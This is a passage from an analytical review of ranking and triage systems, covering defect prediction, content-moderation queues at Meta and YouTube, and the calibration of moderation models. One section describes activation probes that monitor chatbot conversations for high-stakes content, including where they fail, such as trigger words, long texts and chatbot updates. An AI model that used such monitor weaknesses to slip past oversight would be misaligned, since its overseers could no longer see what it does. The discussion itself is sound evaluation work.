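When the actionable class included only confirmed cases, the model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.66, and its F1 of 0.61 narrowly beat the baseline's 0.57. Keeping only confirmed false alarms, in a partly different set of projects, did not help. Some of the features' apparent weakness therefore came from the labels researchers had used to judge them.

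Two of the research teams then developed a better model together, which Yedida, Kang and colleagues (2022) describe in *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings*. They used 768 hand-checked warnings from eight projects. The type of model recommended by earlier studies had a median AUC of only 41% on these data. The new method adds artificial examples of the rarer class, trains on about a tenth of the labels, adjusts the boundary between the classes near individual data points, and searches for good settings. Its median AUC was 92%, with perfect results on four projects, and leaving out any of the four steps made the results worse.

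That is a large improvement, but the test sets must have been small. On the project Ant, the older model had an AUC of zero, far below the 50% expected by chance. That is hard to explain except by a very small or unusual sample. In Kang and colleagues' corrected data, the Commons project had only four test warnings, two of them actionable, so a random order would rank them perfectly one time in six.

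The data may also omit warnings that developers leave alone. According to Yedida and colleagues, the 768 warnings are those left from the 1,357 after duplicates and undecided cases were removed. If so, all 768 had disappeared from the code, and the test provides little evidence about warnings that stay there, which a ranker in daily use also has to handle.

### How fast models of code changes age

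Other rankers score each code change when a developer submits it, so that colleagues can review the riskiest changes while the work is still fresh. Software engineers call this just-in-time defect prediction. In *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, McIntosh and Kamei (2018) studied how such models perform as they age, using 37,524 changes to Qt (an application toolkit) and OpenStack (a cloud computing platform).

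The features came in six families. Size is the number of lines added and deleted, diffusion is how widely a change spreads across files, and history describes earlier changes to the same files. Two families measure the experience of the author and of the reviewers. The last describes the review itself, including how many comments it drew and how long it took.

A bug may not surface until months after the change that caused it, so a standard algorithm labelled the changes by working backwards from bug fixes. It found the lines that each fix altered and marked the last change to those lines before the fix as the cause.

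McIntosh and Kamei divided each project's history into periods of three or six months. For each period, they trained one model on that period alone and another on the whole history up to that point, then tested both on every later period. One year after training, the models ranked changes considerably worse, and their predicted probabilities were less accurate. Models trained on the whole history did not stay accurate for longer than those trained on a single period. McIntosh and Kamei recommend retraining on changes from the last three months.

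Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, repeated the OpenStack half of the study with better labels. They classified all 1,880 issue reports behind the data by hand. About 60% described bugs caused by a change to OpenStack, 11% described "extrinsic" bugs, and 29% were not bug reports. Extrinsic bugs appear when something outside the code changes, such as a library or the requirements. No earlier change to OpenStack caused them, so the algorithm had wrongly labelled some changes as their source.

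Removing only the extrinsic bugs raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.16 in the comparison of three-month models. In the original study, the AUC of models trained on a single period fell by 0.03 to 0.34 after a year. With the corrected labels, it fell by 0.08 to 0.19. Bad labels seem to have caused much of the variation, including the largest losses, but a clear decline remained.

Each of these losses is the difference between a model's AUC in its training period and its AUC a year later. This probably overstates ageing, because models usually do better on the data they learned from than on anything new. One model trained on the third quarter of the OpenStack data had already lost 7 points of AUC by the fourth quarter.

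Testing an old and a new model on the same later changes is fairer. When tested this way, OpenStack models trained on the most recent quarter scored 6 to 10 points higher than those trained on the first quarter. This gap is a better estimate of how much performance a team would lose by never retraining. It is still substantial on a scale where random guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

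### When importance moves but accuracy does not

McIntosh and Kamei also measured how much each family of features contributed to a model. They used the Wald χ² statistic, which increases with the strength of the evidence that a group of features is related to the outcome:

importance of a family = the family's Wald χ² ÷ the model's total Wald χ²

These shares varied widely in the three-month OpenStack models, from 3% to 37% for size and from 2% to 59% for review. After Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues removed the extrinsic bugs, size ranged from 20% to 49% and review from 6% to 26%. The bad labels had made size look less important and review's share look more variable.

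A replication by Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021), *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, gives a reason for caution about reading such shifts in feature importance as decoupling. They reproduced McIntosh and Kamei's results on the original data, then examined more than 218,000 changes made between 1996 and 2010 in four other projects: two parts of the programming environment Eclipse, the browser project Mozilla, and the database PostgreSQL. Feature importance again rose and fell from one six-month period to the next, and size was not always the most important family of features, but older models predicted bugs about as well as newer ones.

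Older models may have performed slightly worse than newer ones. In one of the Eclipse projects, a model trained on the second period had an AUC of 0.69 in the seventh, compared with 0.73 for a model trained on the sixth. Jahanshahi and colleagues also note that the best scores mostly came from recent training data. However, the test period affected the scores more than the model's age did, and there was no obvious consistent decline.

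The type of model does not explain the difference between the two studies. The replication used random forests, but rerunning it with logistic regression, as in the original study, led to the same conclusion. Jahanshahi and colleagues point out that their four projects were not evolving rapidly, whereas Qt and OpenStack were. The new data also lacked measures of code review, the family of features whose importance had changed most in OpenStack.

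The best amount of old data to train on also differed between projects. On the four slower projects, models trained on the whole history had AUCs 1 or 2 points higher than models trained on the latest six months. On Qt and OpenStack, recent data worked better. Jahanshahi and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, training on a sample that favours recent changes. With five periods of data, the sample would include all of the fifth period, 80% of the fourth, 60% of the third, and so on. This produced more accurate probabilities but made no clear difference to the ranking.

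A feature's importance can change without any decoupling because it is a share of the model's total χ². Suppose size has a χ² of 40 in a model with a total of 100. If the review features become more informative and their χ² rises from 10 to 60, the total becomes 150 and size's share falls from 40% to 27%, even though size may predict bugs as well as before.

Overlap between features has a similar effect. Changes with many lines also tend to touch many files, so a model can rely on either measure. Both studies removed one feature from each pair with a correlation above 0.7, but weaker overlap remained. A few unusual changes in one period can therefore shift weight between size and diffusion while hardly affecting the ranking.

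Stable importance shares also don't prove that the features still work. If every family becomes half as informative, all the χ² values fall together and the shares stay the same, although the model has become much worse.

A more direct test examines a feature and its target together. A team can check whether changes of more than 500 lines and small changes each cause bugs as often as they did last year. It can also run last year's model and a new one on the same recent changes. A shift in a feature's importance is a reason to run these checks, but it counts as decoupling only if they confirm it.

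### Probes as a first filter for AI conversations

Companies that run chatbots also have to triage conversations. A second language model can read each conversation and judge whether it needs attention, but doing this for all of them takes a lot of computation. An activation probe is a first filter that takes much less. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers as its features. The chatbot has already computed them, so the probe adds almost no computation.

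McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to find conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. The probes took their input from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. For a text of n tokens, a typical probe computes

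score = σ(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)

Here cₜ measures how strongly the activations at token t suggest high stakes, wₜ is the weight given to that token, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version every weight is 1/n, so the probe takes an average. The attention probe, which did best in development, learns which tokens to weight more heavily.

McKenzie and colleagues created the training texts by having the language model GPT-4o invent situations and then write messages that a user might send in them. In early attempts, a few words like "trivial" gave away the answer, so they changed the procedure and removed texts that a simple word-counting model could classify from such words. They tested on six other collections of text, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. Five of the six came from human sources.

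On average, the probes had an AUC above 0.91 on these unfamiliar texts, comparable to language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. The largest language models did better. When each method wrongly flagged 1% of the low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%.

The probe's precision would be lower at realistic rates of high-stakes conversations. Half the test texts were high-stakes, so about 98% of the probe's flags at that setting were correct. If only 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 430 of them along with 990 harmless ones, a precision of 30%. The ranking would be no worse, but there would be many more harmless conversations to produce false alarms.

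For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues recommend using the probe as a first stage, with a language model or a person checking what it flags. A team could then accept more false alarms from the probe to miss fewer real cases. If the probe flagged 20% of harmless conversations, the second stage would still have to read about 20,000 of the 100,000, roughly a fivefold reduction.

They also tested a related method that sends a language model only the texts whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages the model's score with the probe's. In one case, sending 40% of the texts worked as well as sending all of them. The median was a sensible choice because half the test texts were high-stakes. In traffic where only 1% are, a conversation with a median score is almost certainly harmless, so a team would need to choose the uncertain range differently.

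Adding 32 labelled texts from the same source as the test data improved the probes considerably, and with more examples they overtook the best language model that worked from a prompt alone. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the language models the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probes. Still, a team could label 32 conversations in an afternoon, and retraining such a small classifier is quick. Artificial training data remained useful even with 256 examples from the test source.

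Some probe errors resemble those of phrase-matching rules. One probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Mild wording such as "minor wound" sometimes made the probe less accurate when the situation was serious. A probe has access to much more than individual words, but its score still partly measures how closely a text resembles the training texts.

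The labels may also inflate the probes' scores. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test texts, so a probe could score well by learning what GPT-4o in particular labels as high stakes. People who labelled samples of the data mostly agreed with GPT-4o, which reduces this concern. McKenzie and colleagues also removed texts that GPT-4o rated as borderline or uncertain. Real traffic includes such conversations, and a filter is likely to do worst on them.

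### From short conversations to long ones

Users may start pasting in whole documents or continuing conversations for hours. A probe's score can behave quite differently on these longer texts, even if the subjects stay the same.

The reason lies in how a probe combines its tokens. Suppose 50 tokens of a message indicate danger. They make up half of a 100-token message but only 0.05% of a 100,000-token one, so in a plain average they almost disappear. Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but creates another problem. If each harmless token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a very high score, a text of n tokens would raise a false alarm with probability

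1 − 0.9999ⁿ

That is about 1% for 100 tokens and 63% for 10,000. Real token scores are not independent, so the actual figures will differ. But a cut-off that suits short messages is likely to be wrong for long ones.

Google DeepMind encountered this shift while preparing probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that training probes on very long texts is a hard engineering problem, even with strong infrastructure. The researchers developed a family of probes called MultiMax, which classified long prompts more accurately than other designs, including one that averages over tokens. Their best probes performed about as well as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and cost much less to run. Google DeepMind now uses probes informed by this work to detect attempts to misuse its models for cyberattacks.

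Averaging had been among the better methods in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, where the stakes often depended on the whole conversation. The best design therefore varies with the task and the length of the text, so a team that chose a design by testing it on short messages would need to test it again on long ones.

The same probe design also gave quite different results depending on the random seed used in training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* recommends training many copies and keeping the one that does best on separate validation data, which also improved results on the test set. But if the validation texts are all short, this procedure may select a probe that works only on short texts.

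These experiments show how well probes transfer to different text. They are weaker evidence about how probes age, because medical notes are not a later version of the training data. To measure ageing, a company would have to train a probe on one month's conversations and test it on those from the following months, as the software studies did with code changes. It would also have to repeat the test whenever it updated the chatbot, because a new model has new activations and the old probe's weights may not work on them.

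### Keeping the future out of the test

The software studies suggest a way to test any ranker on archived data. To estimate how a ranker would have performed during 2025, a team should train it on items from before 1 January 2025, using only the outcomes known by that date. If outcomes take two months to arrive, as they can with card disputes, most items from November and December will have no final label by then. The team can leave those items out or use provisional labels, but it cannot use outcomes it learned later.

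An evaluation should also remove test items that were already in the training data. Matching identification numbers may not catch them all, because the same warning can move to another line or reappear under a new number. A lookup like Kang and colleagues', which copies the label of the most similar old item, is a useful check. If it works nearly as well as the full model, duplicates are a likely reason.

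Track-record features need a separate cut-off date for each item. For a warning that appears on 10 March, D(p) should use only the verdicts developers had given by 10 March. If 40 warnings of its pattern had a verdict by then and 12 were actionable, D(p) is 0.30, even if developers fixed another 20 in April. A random split into training and test data breaks this rule, and so does a feature table computed once from the finished archive. The safest method is to store every feature's value when the item arrives, so nobody has to reconstruct it later.

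When Kang and colleagues rebuilt the track records, they counted a past warning as actionable only if it had disappeared by the snapshot date. Recent warnings that developers fixed after that date therefore counted against their pattern. This made the features look worse than they would have with complete outcomes, but the test was realistic because a live system would have faced the same delay.

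The comparison should include a trivial baseline, which for a queue could be a random order. Its precision equals the overall share of failures. If 40% of new warnings are actionable, a developer who checks 100 at random will find about 40, and a ranker with 45% precision would find only five more. Ranking by a single obvious feature, such as the size of a code change, is a harder baseline to beat. In a study of ageing, it is essential to compare the new model with last year's model, left unchanged, on the same items.

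One test period is not enough to show that a ranker is outdated. In the four slower software projects, scores depended more on the test period than on the model's age, so a team that tested its ranker on a single bad half-year could have mistaken a difficult period for an outdated model. Testing old and new models over several periods separates the two explanations, because both models do badly in a difficult period, but the new one does better if the old one is outdated.

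## Content moderation: a field experiment and the platforms' own reports

Unlike an archive, a field trial can run two rankers on live posts at the same time and collect verdicts on the posts each one picks. Meta ran such a trial in August 2021, and Avadhanula and colleagues published the result the next year. They describe how Meta ranked posts when about 15,000 reviewers judged over two million of them a day. The company has since changed both its rules and its methods.

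### Quotas, a general model, then a bandit

Meta first built a separate model for each type of violation and gave each type a fixed share of the reviewers' time. Reviewers assigned to nudity kept checking for it even on a day when there was little of it and hate speech was surging.

Meta then moved to a single model, Whole Post Integrity Embeddings (WPIE), which scored posts for all types of violation. WPIE did better than the quotas overall, but it was less precise on a given type of violation than a model built for that type. Meta retrained WPIE periodically, but reviewers saw too few new kinds of post for the model to keep up with new trends.

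The third system brought the specialised models back as features. It used a bandit algorithm, which learns by trying options and observing the results. The algorithm learned from reviewers' verdicts how much weight to give each specialised model, and adjusted the weights as the verdicts changed.

### How the bandit learns which models to trust

Each specialised model gives a post a score x. The bandit divides each model's scores into ranges and learns a multiplier β for each range:

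predicted severity = β × x

When reviewers judge a post, they determine its actual severity y, which is zero if the post breaks no rule. The multiplier for a range is then

β = sum of (x × y) ÷ sum of x²

with both sums taken over the reviewed posts in that range.

After the 2021 football final, for example, Meta added an emoji model by hand because retraining its existing models would have taken too long. The new model used sentiment analysis to estimate how likely each post was to be abusive. The bandit then had to estimate how useful the new model was.

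Suppose the emoji model gives each of 100 posts a score of 0.8, and reviewers find that 40 of them are abusive, each with a severity of 2. The average severity across the 100 posts is 0.8, so β is 1 and the next post with that score has a predicted severity of 0.8. Later the abusers move to other symbols, and reviewers find only 10 abusive posts among the latest 100. Calculated from those 100 posts alone, β is 0.25 and the predicted severity is 0.2.

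A post's final score is the highest prediction that any model gives it. If the emoji model now predicts 0.2 for a post and an older hate-speech model predicts 0.5, the post enters the queue at 0.5. Staff can see which model's prediction was used, and this helps them investigate a sudden rise in one kind of violation. But the highest of many noisy predictions tends to be too high, because choosing the highest favors predictions that err upward, as it does at the top of any ranking.

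The bandit also adds a bonus for uncertainty. It ranks posts with β + u instead of β, where

u = σ × √(ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ sum of x²)

Here σ measures how much the verdicts vary around the predictions, and a smaller δ gives a larger bonus. If σ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a model has only four reviewed posts at a score of 0.8, the bonus adds 0.87 to the predicted severity of its next post. After 100 reviews, the bonus is 0.17. A new model is therefore tested quickly, and loses its advantage once reviewers have judged enough of its posts.

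The bandit gives older verdicts less weight by multiplying each one's weight by a factor γ for every hour since the post arrived, and it discards verdicts beyond a certain age. Avadhanula and colleagues do not publish the value of γ, but if it were 0.99, a verdict would have 79% of its weight after a day and 18% after a week.

Discounting can also bring a model's posts back into review. Suppose reviewers stop seeing the emoji model's posts when β is 0.25. A week later β is still 0.25, because both sums have shrunk in the same proportion. But the smaller sum of x² raises the bonus from 0.17 to 0.40, so the optimistic prediction rises from 0.37 to 0.60 and some of these posts may reach reviewers again. This solves a problem with ordinary track-record features, which stop changing once nobody reviews the class.

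The exploration bonus multiplies the model's score, so a post that scores zero on every model gets no bonus. The bandit can therefore detect that a known warning sign has become more or less reliable, but it cannot discover a kind of violation that all of its models miss. Lykouris and Weng also count the bandit among the methods whose bonus ignores how much a label would help with later posts.

Meta updated the multipliers every five minutes. The system kept running totals of x × y and x² instead of recalculating them from all past posts, which replaced tens of thousands of database queries with one. Frequent updates help only if verdicts also arrive quickly, and a small increase in workload can delay them greatly. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) simulated Facebook's queues in *QUEST* and, in the simulation, moved one queue to a different review centre. The share of time reviewers there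 were busy rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait for a verdict rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

Staff can't tell from a falling multiplier why a model has become less useful. If Meta dropped its rule against a certain phrase, reviewers would start passing posts that contain it, and the phrase model's multiplier would fall just as if abusers had changed their wording. The queue would adjust correctly in both cases. But if Meta later restored the rule, the bandit would need new verdicts before it raised the multiplier again.

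Avadhanula and colleagues report that Meta became substantially faster at finding and removing new variants of violating posts, but they give no figures for this and do not show how the emoji model's weight changed over time. The case illustrates how the system should respond to decoupling, but the evidence that the system works comes from the trial.

### The trial of August 2021

From 9 to 20 August 2021, Meta compared the bandit with WPIE in markets across several continents. Reviewers judged 1,184,526 items ranked by WPIE and 963,908 ranked by the bandit. The bandit raised integrity value, Meta's main measure of what its reviews achieve, by an estimated 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%).

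The bandit's side of the trial completed 19% fewer reviews. Avadhanula and colleagues report the 13% gain for a fixed reviewer capacity, but they do not explain why the number of reviews differed. The bandit may have picked posts that take longer to judge, or its side may have been smaller. If 13% is the gain in total value for the same amount of reviewer time, the value of an average review rose by about 39%.

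They also estimate that WPIE would need 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the bandit. At 2,000 hours per reviewer, that is 390 full-time reviewers, or less than 3% of 15,000 reviewers. This seems low for a 13% gain. Reviewers start with the most valuable posts, so 3% more time should normally add less than 3% more value. The estimate presumably covers only some of Meta's reviewers.

Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through the trial because of world events. These languages are spoken mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, while the trial was running. The trial therefore has no results from the markets where the news probably caused a sudden change in what people posted, which is when an adaptive ranker should be most useful. Dropping them may still have been sensible if the events disrupted staffing or forced Meta to override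 its usual queues.

The trial tested the whole system at once, so any of the bandit's differences from WPIE could have produced the gain. The bandit had more specialised models, a separate correction for each, a bonus for uncertainty and a preference for recent verdicts. To measure the value of adapting to change, Meta would have needed a third group in which the bandit's multipliers stayed fixed at their first-day values. If that version had performed as well as the live one for twelve days, most of the gain would have come from combining more models.

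The two sides may also have affected each other. Makhijani and colleagues warn that experiments on Facebook's review system are difficult because each reviewer can work on several queues. If the bandit's posts took longer to judge and the same people handled both queues, WPIE's posts would have waited longer and gained more views before removal. Avadhanula and colleagues do not describe how they separated the reviewers, so the size of any effect is unknown.

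Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence than a replay of old data, because reviewers judged the posts the new ranker chose. It was probably too short to show how people who post abuse would respond to the new ranker over several months.

### What integrity value measures

Integrity value has the form

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant stops popular posts from crowding out severe ones. Suppose one post has a severity of 10 and 200 predicted views, and another has a severity of 1 and 5,000 predicted views. Without the constant, their values are 2,000 and 5,000, so the popular post comes first. With a constant of 1,000, the values are 12,000 and 6,000, so the severe post comes first.

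The outcome of the trial was partly a forecast, because nobody can observe how many views a post would have received if Meta had not removed it. Both systems prioritise posts with high predicted views, so they will tend to select posts whose forecasts are too high. Using the same forecasts for both should cancel some of the error, but the comparison is still biased if one system favours overestimated posts more than the other does.

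Severity depends on the weight Meta assigns to each type of violation. If the bandit's gain came mostly from one heavily weighted type, different weights could make the gain much smaller, or larger. The published result is a single figure for all types and markets, so readers cannot check whether one type accounts for most of the gain.

The measure also counts only posts that reached reviewers, so two rankers could have the same integrity value even if one missed far more violations than the other.

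*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, which has two authors at Meta, has the same difficulty. It lists three ways platforms order their queues: by the probability of a violation, or by that probability times either recent views or predicted remaining views. It proposes waiting a little before reviewing a video whose popularity is still unclear, in case it attracts few viewers anyway. In simulations, this reduced violating views by at least 3.6%. The view histories came from real YouTube videos, but the researchers made up the probabilities of a violation. They measured predicted violating views rather than actual ones, because the true verdict on an unreviewed post is unknown.

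### Proactive rate and prevalence

Platforms also publish figures about their moderation, and two of Facebook's have led to very different conclusions. The first is the proactive rate:

proactive rate = removed posts that the platform found first ÷ all removed posts

In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), Guy Rosen, then the company's vice-president of integrity, puts this rate at over 97% for hate speech, up from 23.6% when Facebook began to report it. The second figure is prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of violating posts, which Facebook estimates from a sample. Rosen reports a prevalence of about 0.05% for hate speech, down by almost half over the previous three quarters.

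The proactive rate leaves out the posts that nobody removed. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts, Facebook's systems find 388 of them and user reports lead to the removal of another 97. The proactive rate is 388 ÷ 485 = 80%. If the company then handles far fewer reports and removes only 12 posts because of them, the rate rises to 388 ÷ 400 = 97%, even though the systems still find 388 posts and the company removes 85 fewer in total.

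According to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, summarising an October 2021 Wall Street Journal report, Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints in 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. Internal documents indicate that these changes made the company more dependent on automatic enforcement and inflated the technology's apparent success. This may be a causal Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, since the company's own actions changed the measure without improving what it was meant to track.

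Rosen writes that the proactive rate doesn't measure what Facebook misses, and calls prevalence the most important measure. Prevalence is estimated from a sample of everything people view, so the sample can include hateful posts that no model flagged. Reviewers label the sample, and they make mistakes. Makhijani and colleagues mention a Facebook system called CLARA that estimates both the prevalence of violations and how often reviewers are wrong.

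Prevalence is an average, though. When Facebook first reported it in November 2020, the figure was 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. The Anti-Defamation League, a civil-rights organisation, objected that Facebook's algorithms can amplify hate speech for users who already look for it (Fortune, 2020). If all the hateful views at a prevalence of 0.05% went to 1% of users with average viewing habits, those users would see 500 hateful posts in every 10,000, and everyone else would see none. Facebook agreed that the figure is a poor guide to individual users' experience.

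Prevalence also can't show whether a particular ranker is working. It can fall because the ranker finds more hate speech, because people post less of it, or because Facebook shows doubtful posts to fewer people. Rosen attributes a significant part of the decline to better AI systems, but he gives no comparison that would separate their effect from that of the other causes. A class feature could stop working while prevalence stayed level, if Facebook reduced the reach of doubtful posts at the same time.

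### How much hate speech did Facebook remove?

The internal documents contain estimates of something closer to recall. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automatic systems removed posts that accounted for 2% of the views of hate speech on Facebook. He thought getting beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term would be very hard without a major change of strategy. In March 2021, another team put the share at 3% to 5% for hate speech and at 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

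These estimates are compatible with a proactive rate of 97%. In the example above, Facebook's systems found 97% of the posts the company removed but under 4% of all hateful posts on the site.

These estimates are harder to compare with ordinary recall because they count views instead of posts. If a hateful post would have had 1,000 views but a system deletes it after 10, an analyst who counts actual views credits the system with 10. Deleting the post before anyone saw it would earn no credit. The estimates may therefore understate the harm that Facebook prevented, depending on how the employees counted, which the Fox Business summary doesn't describe. The summary also refers in one place to a share of posts and in others to a share of views, which can be very different.

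Rosen replied that removal is only one way to reduce hate speech. Facebook sets a high threshold for automatic removal, partly to protect people who describe or condemn abuse they have suffered, and it reduces the reach of posts that fall below the threshold. His point about the total effect is fair, but he wrote the post to defend the company against the reporting, and he does not directly dispute the 3% to 5% estimate. Most likely, automatic removal caught a small part of the hate speech and Facebook relied heavily on limiting the spread of the rest.

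### When reviewers went home

In March 2020 the pandemic kept many moderators out of their offices, and YouTube let its automatic systems remove more videos without a person checking them first. According to its transparency figures, YouTube removed about 6 million videos in the first quarter of that year and more than 11 million in the second. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the second-quarter removals. YouTube restored about half of the appealed videos, up from about 25% in the first quarter.

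The features may have been as informative as before. Removing more videos means removing lower-scoring ones, and a smaller share of those will break the rules. YouTube also chose to accept more wrongful removals in sensitive areas such as child safety, because it thought missing a violation there would be worse.

Appeals are only a rough measure of how many removals were mistakes. YouTube restored less than 1.5% of all the videos it removed, but many people whose videos were wrongly removed may not have appealed. YouTube generally withheld penalties for removals that no person had checked, which gave uploaders less reason to object. But those who did appeal probably had unusually strong cases, so the true share of wrongful removals could be close to the restored share or much higher.

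Between the first and second quarters, people also began spending more time at home and posting about a new disease, and YouTube wrote new rules on medical misinformation. So although the change in appeals is good evidence that automatic removal without review produced more mistakes, it is a poor estimate of how many more. Appeals also don't measure the violations that the systems missed, since nobody appeals against a decision to leave a video up.

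### Back to user reports

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced it would stop looking automatically for less severe violations of its rules and would wait for users to report them. It kept automatic detection for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. The company said its systems had been removing too many harmless posts, and estimated that one or two in ten removals might have been mistakes.

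After such a change, the proactive rate for the affected rules should fall even if the models are as good as before. Comparing 2024 with 2025 would mostly measure the effect of the new policy.

Relying on user reports also changes which verdicts reach the ranker. If reviewers see a type of post only when someone has reported it, they can check a class feature only on reported posts. Members of a group that shares a hateful view are unlikely to report one another, so a feature could stop working inside such groups without anyone noticing. People can also report posts to silence an opponent. But users may report a new form of abuse that none of the models detects and that the bandit's exploration could not find.

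Meta has moved roughly half of its human moderation requests to large language models. Whether this works depends partly on how well the models can identify which of their own answers a person should check.

### Calibration for every group

Probabilities that are right on average can be wrong for particular groups of posts. Suppose a model gives 1,000 posts a 50% chance of breaking the rules, and 500 of them do, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Half the posts are in Portuguese and half are in Turkish, but 350 of the violations are in Portuguese and only 150 are in Turkish. A queue that treats all 1,000 posts alike wastes time on the Turkish posts and reaches the Portuguese ones too late.

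A model is multicalibrated if its probabilities are accurate within many overlapping groups as well as overall. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta multicalibrates models at scale. Earlier methods required engineers to list every group in advance, but MCGrad trains a set of small decision trees on the posts' features and the original model's prediction. The trees find combinations of features and scores where the predictions are wrong, such as Turkish posts with scores near 0.5, and correct them. Correcting one group can make the predictions for another worse, so the method repeats the process on the corrected predictions until the error on held-out data stops falling.

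Meta tested MCGrad on 27 models in live use. All of them already had Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a single curve to all the scores and so leaves their order unchanged. MCGrad can change the order, for example by lowering the score of a Turkish post and raising that of a Portuguese one. It did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of the 27 models. In tests on 120 other models, it reduced calibration error in 86% and improved a measure of precision and recall in 77%.

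In a second round with 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth of them. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and found that most came from mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. In some cases the training and test sets clearly came from different populations.

These accidents resemble what happens when the data change over time. MCGrad uses a random part of its training data to determine when to stop training, which protects it from fitting noise but cannot show whether next month's posts will be different. A correction learned for Turkish posts in spring could do harm in autumn. MCGrad also needs labels from every group, and if a ranker has rarely sent Turkish posts to reviewers, few of those posts will have labels. Tax and colleagues do not say how many of the models were for moderation, so the results show that the method works on Meta's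 models in general.

### Predicting when a language model is wrong

When a platform uses a language model as a moderator, people can check only some of the model's decisions, so the platform has to rank the decisions by how likely they are to be wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to do this triage.

The language model can answer that a post breaks the rule, that it does not, that there is too little evidence to decide, or that the rule itself is unclear. The second model's features are the probabilities the language model assigned to the possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it gave one of the two inconclusive answers. Distinguishing between the inconclusive answers is useful because a senior reviewer may be able to settle a case with too little evidence, but an unclear rule has to be rewritten.

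In one test GPT-4o-mini had judged about 900 pairs of a text and a rule, and 150 of its answers were wrong. The simplest way to choose answers for review is to look for a small gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest answers. The published scores imply these results:

| Ranking method | Sent to reviewers | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
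| Gap between the top two answers | 331 | 117 | 33 | 214 |
| Second model | 148 | 105 | 45 | 43 |

The second model caught slightly fewer errors than the simpler method, with less than half the reviews. Of the items it queued for review, 71% were errors, compared with 35% for the simpler method.

Bachar and colleagues also report a large financial saving, which is less convincing. They put the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of a missed error. Their formula subtracts the cost of every error that a reviewer catches, but the count of missed errors already excludes these, so each catch counts twice. By this formula, the second model reduces the cost from $127 with no review to $38. If each catch counts once, the second model costs as much as 140 missed errors, compared with 150 for no review and 245 for the simpler method. At these prices, a review saves money only if the answer has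 more than a 64% chance of being wrong. A cut-off chosen on that basis would probably send fewer answers to reviewers and save somewhat more.

On a harder set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the second model ranked GPT-4o-mini's errors better than the simple gap did, with an AUC of 89% compared with 84%, but ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's errors worse, at 68% compared with 75%. Such a model also relies on proxies to rank errors, so a platform would need fresh labels to check it whenever the language model or the content changed.

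A language model's confidence is most useful for review if it is lower on the answers that are wrong. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven existing safety benchmarks. The models made different kinds of mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this by dividing each model's log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 4, for example, a stated probability of 98% becomes 73%. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but did not change the items' order, so reviewers would still have received the same items.

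Sending the least confident half of the items to human reviewers helped some models much more than others. The error rate on the remaining half was 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 17.3% on all items. For OLMo-2-7B it was 24.7%, compared with 32.2%, so the model made many of its mistakes on items where its confidence was relatively high, and this kind of review would miss them. Reviewing half of all items would also be a very large workload for a platform, and reviewing fewer would leave more of the errors uncorrected.

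As with the activation probes, precision would be much lower where few items are harmful. At its measured error rates, Gemma-2-9B would flag about 460 of the 500 failures in the running example along with 27,000 harmless items, a precision below 2%. Ordinary posts should cause fewer false alarms, because some of the benchmarks contain harmless items that researchers wrote to look dangerous. Models built for moderation had fewer false alarms, but they could miss many harmful items outside the categories they were trained on. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items.

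Most of the models tested were small and openly available, all the items were in English, and a large platform may well use a stronger model. Hu asked the models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it alone, then swapped the two letters. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap turned a model that mostly raised false alarms into one that mostly missed harmful items, or the reverse. A platform could therefore change its error rates by editing a prompt, even if its rules, users and model stayed the same.

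## Random audits and other independent checks

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small share of tax returns, so it ranks them by risk. It also audits some returns chosen at random, whatever their risk score. These random audits can reveal unpaid tax in returns that the ranking would not have selected.

### Two kinds of tax audit

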